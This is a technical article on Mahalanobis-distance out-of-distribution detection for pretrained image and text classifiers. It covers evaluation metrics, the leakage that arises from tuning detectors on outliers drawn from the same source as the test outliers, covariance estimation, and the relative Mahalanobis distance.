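# Mahalanobis-distance out-of-distribution detection on pretrained classifiers: fitting layer weights on outliers and the problem of leakage

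## Outliers, pretrained classifiers and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Such inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers, while inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). For an image classifier, an outlier usually shows a class absent from training, such as a mountain when the network's only classes are ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

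Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a classifier's internal response to an input lies from its typical responses to the training classes. They computed this distance at several layers and summed the results, with one weight per layer. They fitted the weights on example outliers, which in their main results came from the same dataset as the outliers used to score the detector. Later researchers objected to this because people who deploy a detector rarely have samples of the outliers it will receive.

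### What a classifier does with an unfamiliar input

A deep classifier passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer uses the output of earlier layers to compute a vector of numbers called activations, which are that layer's features for the image. The final layer computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The layer before it is the penultimate layer, and its features are the summary of the image that the final layer uses to classify it. A pretrained classifier has finished training, so its weights no longer change.

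The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to 1 over the known classes, so none can be assigned to "none of these". Such models are built on the premise that every test input comes from the same distribution as the training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

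Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of about 0.976. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 give the same probability, although each is lower by 5. An input can therefore have low logits for every class and still get high confidence if one logit is higher than the rest. A modest lead is enough, because the exponential turns it into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and obtained a mean confidence of 91%.

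*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier's confidence can approach certainty far from its training data. The proof covers networks built on the ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually stays in a single region. There the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1. The result holds for almost every $x$, under the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in a region.

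Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They also measured confidence on real images, using a network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, although it had no class for digits. Confidence was lower on these outliers, but still far above the 0.1 that an even spread over ten classes would give.

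### Near and far outliers

Outliers differ in how much they resemble the training classes. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) and the same number of images (50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing), but it has a hundred classes instead of ten. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) describes the classes of the two datasets as similar but disjoint. CIFAR-100 images are therefore near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, since they are also photographs of single objects, but of different kinds. Images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers whose ten classes are the digits, are far-OOD for the same classifier. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, the near-OOD datasets differ from the training data in what the images show, while the far-OOD datasets also differ clearly in visual style or domain.

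This distinction is hard to make with larger label sets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) kept the grouping by content for CIFAR in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor to that benchmark. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, they sorted the outlier datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so "near" there means little more than "hard". *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses both groupings.

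### Two older detectors

A post-hoc detector works on a trained classifier without retraining it. It scores each input and flags the input as an outlier if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Lee and colleagues compared their method with two earlier post-hoc detectors, both of which use the softmax output.

The maximum softmax probability, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the predicted class, and a low value marks an outlier. Only the threshold needs tuning. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that this probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself, and relied only on its tendency to be lower for outliers than for ID inputs.

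*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to this score. It first shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class, then divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The shift tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of outliers, which makes the two groups easier to separate. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using outliers.

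The theorem on ReLU networks applies to both detectors. Hein and colleagues point out that changing the temperature does not help. A gap between logits that grows without bound still does so after division by $T$. Instead of the softmax output, Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis score, which is based on the distance from an input's features to the nearest class.

### AUROC, TNR at 95% TPR and FPR95

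Accuracy is a bad measure for a detector because, if outliers are rare, a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right. Researchers therefore report how well the scores separate ID inputs from outliers. Lee et al. and Liang et al. count ID inputs as the positive class, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector keeps, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outliers that it wrongly keeps, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of outliers that it catches.

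Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen ID input. The AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose a detector assigns distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four ID inputs, and distances of 3.5 and 5 to two outliers. The outlier at 5 is farther out than all four ID inputs, and the outlier at 3.5 is farther out than three of them. The outlier therefore has the larger distance in seven of the eight possible pairs of one outlier and one ID input, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

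TNR at 95% TPR is the share of outliers caught at a single threshold, the one that keeps 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 is the share missed at that threshold, so the two add up to 1. In the example, a threshold must keep all four ID inputs to reach 95%. It therefore sits at 4 or just above, where it catches the outlier at 5 and misses the one at 3.5, so both metrics are 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues count outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. On the same six distances, the threshold would have to drop below 3.5 to catch both outliers. The detector would then flag one of the four ID inputs, giving an FPR95 of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that the AUROC is the same under either convention, because reversing the sign of every score and swapping the labels doesn't change which pairs are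 ranked correctly.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold that matters. Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the outliers. The maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 89.88% but caught only 32.47% of the outliers at 95% TPR. ODIN's AUROC was slightly higher, at 96.65%, but it caught 86.55% of the outliers at the same TPR.

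ODIN's advantage shrinks on near-OOD images. Using a different network trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on outliers cropped from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, but only from 57.1% to 47.2% on outliers from CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, FPR95 barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.4%. Near-OOD detection has remained difficult for the simple baseline, maximum softmax probability. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that the baseline's near-OOD AUROC is 88.03% for CIFAR-10 and 80.27% for CIFAR-100.

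Distance-based detection also performs worse on near outliers. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that performance for CIFAR-10 classifiers dropped by 10.9% with the Mahalanobis detector and by 10.6% with ODIN when CIFAR-100 replaced SVHN as the test outliers. Far outliers are not always easier to detect, however. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues, the softmax score separated SVHN no better than CIFAR-100, with AUROCs of 0.850 and 0.856.

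None of these metrics accounts for how common outliers are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are outliers, a threshold at 95% TPR flags about 500 ID inputs and at most 10 outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other.

### Four kinds of data

Data serve four roles in building and scoring a detector. ID training data are used to train the classifier and, for the Mahalanobis detector, to estimate the typical features of each class. ID validation data are other images of the known classes, held out for choosing settings. Tuning outliers are any outliers used to set a parameter of the detector, such as ODIN's temperature or the weight of a layer. Test outliers are scored together with fresh ID images to compute the published result.

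Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues filled these roles differently for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Role | 2018 experiment with SVHN as outliers | 2023 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ID training data | CIFAR-10 training images | CIFAR-10 training images |
| ID validation data | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images |
| Tuning outliers | 1,000 SVHN images | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes |
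| Test outliers | SVHN images | CIFAR-100, other Tiny ImageNet classes, SVHN and three further datasets |

The practice in the middle column goes back to ODIN. For each outlier dataset, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ on them, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then computed the published result on the remaining images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that the method therefore uses a separately chosen $\varepsilon$ for each outlier dataset in the benchmark. For one CIFAR-10 network, the chosen value was 0 for cropped images from LSUN, a dataset of scenes, and 0.0014 for each of the six other outlier datasets. Anyone deploying the detector has to choose a single value before seeing any outliers.

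Liang and colleagues tuned on one outlier dataset, tested on another, and concluded that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". Their figures for that network mostly support this, since six of the seven tuning sets led to identical results. Tuning on the seventh, again the cropped scenes, raised FPR95 on a resized version of Tiny ImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%. ODIN has only two parameters to set this way, whereas the detector of Lee and colleagues has a weight for every layer it uses, plus its own $\varepsilon$.

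Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view and require that tuning outliers and test outliers have no class in common, to avoid "overoptimistic results". They describe earlier work, including ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, as tuning on test samples. This is a little harsh on Liang and colleagues, who kept the tuning images out of the test set but drew both sets from the same source. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that outliers for validation might not exist in practice, and ran a second set of experiments without them.

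Everyone agrees that images used for tuning should not be reused for testing. The dispute is therefore about whether tuning outliers and test outliers may come from the same source at all, or whether that already counts as leakage, meaning the use of information that the detector would not have in the situation its published score is meant to describe.

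## The distance to the nearest class

The simplest form of Lee and colleagues' detector uses only the penultimate layer. It needs the classifier, the training images and their labels, but no outliers. The full version adds input perturbation and layer weights, which need tuning.

Mahalanobis (1936) introduced this distance in *On the generalized distance in Statistics*, after working on how to judge the similarity of human skulls from their measurements.

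### Computing the score

The computation starts with a pass of every training image through the pretrained classifier. A convolutional layer responds to an image with a feature map, which has $F$ channels, each a grid of $H \times W$ activations for different places in the image. Lee and colleagues average each channel over its grid:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_{kij}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, F$$

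Here $a_{kij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $(i, j)$. A map with 512 channels on a 4 by 4 grid has 8,192 activations, and average pooling reduces them to a vector $z$ of 512 features. Pooling discards where in the image each channel responded, but the smaller vector requires much less computation. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that estimating a covariance matrix for 10,000 features took a few minutes at most on a desktop processor, and the time rose abruptly for larger vectors.

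The next step is to average the features of the $N_c$ training images in each class $c$:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

All $N$ training images together then give the tied covariance:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. Each image contributes its deviation from the mean of its own class, so $\hat\Sigma$ describes the spread within classes, not between them.

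For a new input with features $z$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ uses the inverse of this matrix, and the Mahalanobis score $s(x)$ is the smallest of these distances:

$$d_c^2 = (z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c), \qquad s(x) = \min_c d_c^2$$

The inverse covariance matrix rescales each direction by its usual spread. A deviation of $\delta$ along an axis of the cluster where the standard deviation is $\sigma$ adds $(\delta/\sigma)^2$ to the squared distance. The matrix also accounts for correlations, so if two features nearly always rise together, an input where one is high and the other low has a large distance even if neither value is unusual by itself.

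The detector flags the input as OOD if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the scores of ID validation images, the detector accepts about 95% of ID inputs. Choosing $\tau$ this way again requires no outliers.

A threshold doesn't carry over between implementations, because their scores can differ in scale. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, from the detector library pytorch-ood, omits the division by $N$ in the covariance and halves the distance. This makes the scores smaller by a factor of $2N$ but doesn't change their order or the AUROC.

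Lee and colleagues also tried the single-layer score on their 34-layer CIFAR-10 network, with SVHN as the outliers. Its AUROC was 93.92%. At 95% TPR, it caught 54.51% of the outliers, many more than the maximum softmax probability did but far fewer than ODIN. However, ODIN was tuned on SVHN images, unlike the single-layer score.

### From Gaussian classes to softmax

Lee and colleagues justify the distance with a result from Gaussian discriminant analysis, a method of classification that models each class as a Gaussian distribution. Suppose that the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$, that every class has the same covariance $\Sigma$, and that a fraction $\rho_c$ of inputs belong to class $c$. In $D$ dimensions, the density of class $c$ is

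$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 d_c^2\right)$$

Bayes' rule turns these densities into the posterior, the probability of each class given the features. The factor in front of the exponential is the same for every class, so it cancels:

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\rho_c\, e^{-d_c^2/2}}{\sum_k \rho_k\, e^{-d_k^2/2}}$$

The squared distance expands into three terms:

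$$d_c^2 = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

Since $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ does not depend on the class, it also cancels. What remains is linear in $z$:

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\rho_c$$

This is exactly the form of a softmax classifier's final layer. The tied covariance is necessary because, if each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and not cancel.

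The derivation runs from Gaussian classes to softmax, and the reverse does not hold. A softmax classifier specifies $P(c \mid z)$ but says nothing about how common each feature vector is. Take any distribution $p(z)$ of features, however irregular, and define the class densities as

$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid z)\,p(z)}{P(c)}, \qquad P(c) = \int P(c \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

These densities give the same softmax posterior but are generally not Gaussian, so a trained softmax layer is not evidence that its features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might" follow a Gaussian distribution.

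They also support the detector with an experiment in which assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This result supports the estimated class means and the boundaries between classes, but it only weakly supports the detector. The nearest class depends only on differences between distances, and $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ also cancels from those differences. The detector relies on the size of the smallest distance, which the accuracy test does not check.

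### What the softmax discards

An example in two dimensions shows what is lost when that term cancels. Class A has its mean at $(0,0)$ and class B at $(4,0)$. The two classes are equally common, and their tied covariance is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

Both clusters are thus long and flat, with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The formulas above give $w_A = (0,0)$ and $w_B = (1,0)$, and the posterior probability of class A is

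$$P(A \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{z_1-2}}$$

The vertical coordinate $z_2$ has dropped out. Three points show the consequences:

| Point | Euclidean distance to A's mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to B | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 20 | 0.88 |
| (−4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.998 |

The points $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$ have the same posterior because both are nearer to A than to B by the same margin, 4. But $(0,0)$ is the centre of class A, and $(0,2)$ is four standard deviations above it. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of points with a squared distance above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so about 1 in 3,000 members of class A lie at least as far out as $(0,2)$.

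Euclidean distance ranks the last two points in the wrong order. The point $(-4,0)$ is twice as far from A's mean as $(0,2)$, but it lies along the long axis of the cluster, only two standard deviations from the mean. About 14% of class A has a Mahalanobis distance at least that large. A threshold of 6 on the Mahalanobis score would keep at least 95% of ID points, including $(-4,0)$, and would flag $(0,2)$.

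The softmax discards even more information in a real network. With ten classes, the posterior depends on nine differences between logits, and therefore on at most nine directions in feature space. If there are 512 features, an input can move any distance in the other 503 dimensions without changing any class probability. But a large enough movement in any direction raises the Mahalanobis score.

Softmax confidence is a poor guide to distance even in the directions that the softmax uses. Moving from A's mean to $(-4,0)$, away from both classes, raises the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.998. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks behave this way far from their training data. The Mahalanobis score avoids this problem when an input's features are far from every class, but it does not help if the network maps an unfamiliar image to features close to a class mean.

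### Estimating the covariance

In the example the covariance is known, but a real detector has to estimate it. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so for 512 features it has $512 \times 513 / 2 = 131{,}328$ free entries. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and a separate covariance for each of its ten classes would mean estimating about 1.3 million entries. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, too few to produce an invertible matrix for any class.

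*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this shortage of examples as the reason for sharing one covariance among all classes. On either CIFAR dataset, pooling the classes provides 50,000 images to estimate the 131,328 entries, but it requires assuming that every class has a cluster of the same shape and orientation.

**Rank deficiency.** The deviations of $N$ samples from $C$ estimated class means span at most $N - C$ dimensions. If that is fewer than the number of features, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse. Software often uses the pseudo-inverse instead, which inverts the non-zero variances and leaves the zero variances at zero. scikit-learn's *EmpiricalCovariance* stores the pseudo-inverse by default.

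Substituting the pseudo-inverse avoids an error message but can make the detector ignore some deviations. Suppose every training point in the two-dimensional example had the same height as its class mean. The estimate would be $\mathrm{diag}(4, 0)$ and its pseudo-inverse $\mathrm{diag}(0.25, 0)$, so the point $(0,2)$ would score 0 even though no training point deviated from its class mean in that direction. A tiny positive variance causes the opposite problem, because its inverse is so large that a trivial deviation can dominate the score.

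Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate harms detection. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, to recognise what users of a voice assistant wanted, with five examples per class. A covariance estimated from those 60 examples has rank 59 at most, and it gave an AUROC of 84.98%. When they kept the five-example training but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 98.92%. The features could evidently separate the outliers, and the low score came from the poor covariance estimate. Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples, when the matrix was still singular, so the matrix does not strictly need to be invertible.

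**Shrinkage.** A common remedy is to mix the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{D}\,I$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances, so $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/D$ is their average. Shrinkage moves the variance along each axis of the cluster towards this average, which makes every variance positive. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the faulty estimate $\mathrm{diag}(4,0)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(3.8, 0.2)$, and the score of $(0,2)$ rises from 0 to 20, close to its true value of 16.

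Talur and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ on four datasets of user requests. With five examples per class, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 85.13% to 94.39% on one dataset and from 76.63% to 90.23% on another. Setting every off-diagonal entry to zero worked about as well, giving 93.87% and 90.46%. On a dataset with 150 classes and ten examples of each, shrinkage made almost no difference (96.05% with it and 96.07% without), because 1,500 examples were already enough.

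The mixing weight $\alpha$ also has to be set, but this does not require outliers. The Ledoit-Wolf estimator calculates it from the training features by minimising the expected squared error of the covariance. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses this estimator for its shared covariance. The Python library `detectors` offers six covariance estimators and lists the choice as a hyperparameter. Choosing the one that gives the best detection on a set of outliers tunes the covariance on those outliers.

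*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) analyses the limits of the distance when the useful signal lies in directions of high variance, a weakness that shrinkage can't fully repair. In the two-dimensional example, a horizontal shift of 2 from a class mean adds only 1 to the squared distance. Shrinking the true covariance with $\alpha = 0.1$ raises this to about 1.05. The increase is small because such a shift is ordinary variation within the training classes.

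### How unstable the estimates are

An invertible estimate can still be inaccurate. The average squared distance of training points to their own class mean is exactly $D$ when $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance of those same points. New points from the same distribution lie further out, because the estimate has adapted to the accidents of the training sample. For one Gaussian class with $n$ training points, their expected squared distance is

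$$D\,\frac{n+1}{n-D-2}$$

With 512 features, the excess over $D$ is about 11% for 5,000 images and 1% for 50,000. With 2,048 features, it is 70% and 4%. A threshold set on training images would therefore reject too many ID inputs, so it should be set on held-out images.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) reports this gap in simulated Gaussian data and argues that it makes near outliers undetectable. In one experiment, the researchers drew two classes of 1,000 points each in 2,000 dimensions. The tied covariance then has rank at most 1,998, and the AUROC fell to about chance level (50%). With 10,000 points per class, the detector recovered much of its performance.

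In another of their simulations, the amount of training data matters less than the reported results suggest. They shifted the outliers by 8 standard deviations in 2,000 dimensions and measured the separation with Welch's $t$ statistic, the difference between two mean distances divided by its standard error. It rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000, which they attribute to a more stable estimate. But they drew as many test points as training points, and larger test samples raise $t$ even if the overlap stays the same. Dividing $t$ by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, corrects for this. If the distances are roughly normal, the corrected values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.75.

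Even with the exact covariance, the AUROC would be only about 0.76, because the shift adds 64 to a squared distance that averages 2,000 and has a standard deviation of about 63. In this setting, detection is hard mainly because the distance sums 2,000 coordinates and the outliers differ only slightly from in-distribution points. Error in estimating the covariance makes it a little harder.

The simulations also show why the off-diagonal entries are worth estimating. When Maciejewski and colleagues gave half of the ID features a correlation of 0.5 and left the outliers uncorrelated, $t$ rose from 95 to 1,278 with 20,000 training points, which is nearly perfect separation after the same correction.

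Pooling the classes stabilises the covariance estimate in a real network. For a 101-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the $t$ statistic comparing the distances of training and test images averaged 40.12 with a separate covariance for each class and 8.81 with a tied one. Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance, gave 8.86. The difference that remains after pooling is therefore probably due to the network itself, which fits its training images more closely than new ones.

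The more stable estimate did not produce the better detector, however. Maciejewski and colleagues compared four distances on this network and on a 169-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, with the following AUROCs in per cent:

| Training set | Outliers | Euclidean | Separate variances, no correlations | Tied covariance | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.00 | 86.59 | 91.13 | 89.33 |
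| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.38 | 86.30 | 78.18 | 85.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.21 | 85.85 | 81.82 | 81.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.29 | 69.77 | 65.65 | 69.42 |

Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better than the Euclidean distance for a CIFAR-10 network with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. Here the tied covariance was never the best of the four options, and it was the worst on both near-OOD pairs. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it scored almost 8 points lower than the separate covariances, although each of those was estimated from only a tenth of the data. The comparison covers only one network per training set, but estimation error cannot be the main reason the tied covariance did worse, because the separate estimates were noisier.

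## Why the distance works and where it fails

The tied covariance did worst on both near-OOD pairs that Maciejewski and colleagues tested, and there is also a theoretical reason to distrust it. Each logit is an inner product between the features and the class's weight vector, so training tends to push the features of each class away from the origin in their own direction. Clusters that point in different directions don't share a covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, asked why the detector works anyway.

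### Directions that classification does not use

Statisticians call the axes of a cluster its principal components. The squared distance is a sum over them:

$$d_c^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th axis, in descending order, and $y_i$ is the input's deviation from the class mean along that axis. Leaving terms out of the sum shows which axes matter. Kamoi and Kobayashi did this for a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, with 512 features and trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the first nine axes, which account for about 70% of the variance, with the other 503. They describe the cut at nine as arbitrary, but nine is also the number of directions available to a ten-class softmax.

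They also tried a simpler score, the marginal Mahalanobis distance. It ignores the class labels, fits one Gaussian to all training features and measures the distance to the overall mean. With SVHN as the outliers, the results in per cent were:

| Components used | Classification accuracy | AUROC, nearest class mean | AUROC, overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1 | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1 | 88.09 | – |
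| 10 to 512 | 20.5 | 94.05 | 93.94 |

The last 503 components are nearly useless for telling the ten classes apart, yet they detect SVHN as well as the full set does. (Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the accuracies without subtracting class means, so the accuracies correspond to the last column and only roughly to the one before it.)

Detection did not suffer when Kamoi and Kobayashi removed the class labels or the directions that separate the classes. This contradicts the original explanation. Lee and colleagues derived the score from a softmax posterior, which suggests that it measures how confidently the network can assign an input to a known class, and so that removing class information should hurt detection. The result agrees with the algebra, since most of the signal seems to lie in $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, the term that cancels in the softmax.

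SVHN images deviated more than CIFAR-10 images along the low-variance axes. Euclidean distance from the mean gives these small deviations little weight, and its AUROC was only 89.33%.

If the distance and the softmax use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the weighted sum of layer scores. For a CIFAR-100 network with SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC of the marginal version rose from 97.4% to 99.0%. However, they fitted the weights on other SVHN images.

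### Near outliers and the relative distance

The split into components covers one network and one far-OOD dataset. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) did a similar analysis of a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and found nearly the opposite. The outliers were farther out than ID images only along the 120 axes with the largest variance. Along the remaining axes, the two groups had similar average distances, but these axes contributed much of the total distance, and their random variation hid the difference along the first 120. The AUROC was 74.98%.

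A likely reason for the disagreement is that house numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in colour, texture and layout as well as in subject. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have similar colours, textures and layouts, so only features related to the subject can separate them.

Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting a background distance, which gives the relative Mahalanobis distance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(z) = d_c^2(z) - d_0^2(z), \qquad d_0^2(z) = (z-\hat\mu_0)^\top\hat\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_0)$$

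The mean $\hat\mu_0$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$ are computed from all training features, ignoring class. The score is the smallest $\mathrm{RMD}_c$ over the classes. Apart from a constant and a factor of $-2$, $\mathrm{RMD}_c$ is the log of the ratio of the features' density under class $c$ to their density under the single Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu_0$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$.

The relation between the two covariances explains why subtraction helps:

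$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \hat\Sigma + \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}(\hat\mu_c-\hat\mu_0)(\hat\mu_c-\hat\mu_0)^\top$$

The sum on the right measures how far apart the class means are. Along an axis where all the means coincide, it adds nothing, so the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are the same there and their distances cancel. With $C$ classes, the sum has rank at most $C-1$. Inverting $\hat\Sigma_0$ with the Woodbury identity then shows that the relative score depends on at most $C-1$ linear combinations of the features, the same ones that determine the Gaussian softmax posterior. For CIFAR-100 this means at most 99 combinations, close to the 120 axes in which Ren and colleagues saw a difference.

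In the earlier two-dimensional example, with class means at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, the background Gaussian has mean $(2,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(8, 0.25)$:

| Point | Mahalanobis score | Background distance | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), centre of class A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.5 | −0.5 |
| (−4, 0) | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0), halfway between the classes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

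The relative score ranks the halfway point as the most outlying of the four, which suits near outliers that share traits with several known classes. But it can no longer distinguish $(0,2)$ from the centre of class A. The background distance is the marginal distance of Kamoi and Kobayashi, which by itself detected SVHN as well as the full score did. Subtracting it therefore risks removing the signal that identifies far outliers.

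Ren and colleagues tested the change on images, on requests to a voice assistant and on genomic sequences. The AUROCs, in per cent, depended heavily on how they had trained the network:

| Test | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.91 | 81.01 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 67.19 | 79.91 |
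| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.42 | 93.09 |
| User requests | BERT, pretrained only | 75.48 | 91.98 |
| User requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.92 | 97.62 |
| Genomic sequences | Trained from scratch | 53.10 | 68.98 |
| Genomic sequences | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87 | 72.04 |

The gains were large for networks that had seen no labels from the task, but after fine-tuning on the ID classes they vanished for the vision transformer and for user requests. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not separate the classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to cancel. Even where the gain was large, as in the first row, the relative distance beat maximum softmax probability, which reached 80.14%, by only 0.87 points.

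In the genomic experiments, the ordinary distance was also unstable during training. Its AUROC reached 66.19% after 50,000 steps and then fell to 53.10% by step 500,000, although the network's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy. A researcher who has outliers could stop training at the peak, but that would be another way of tuning on them.

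*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2026) formally connects the relative Mahalanobis distance to a family of Bayesian mixture models and generalises the distance. Its models improve on existing detectors mainly when the classes differ in covariance or have few examples each.

### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

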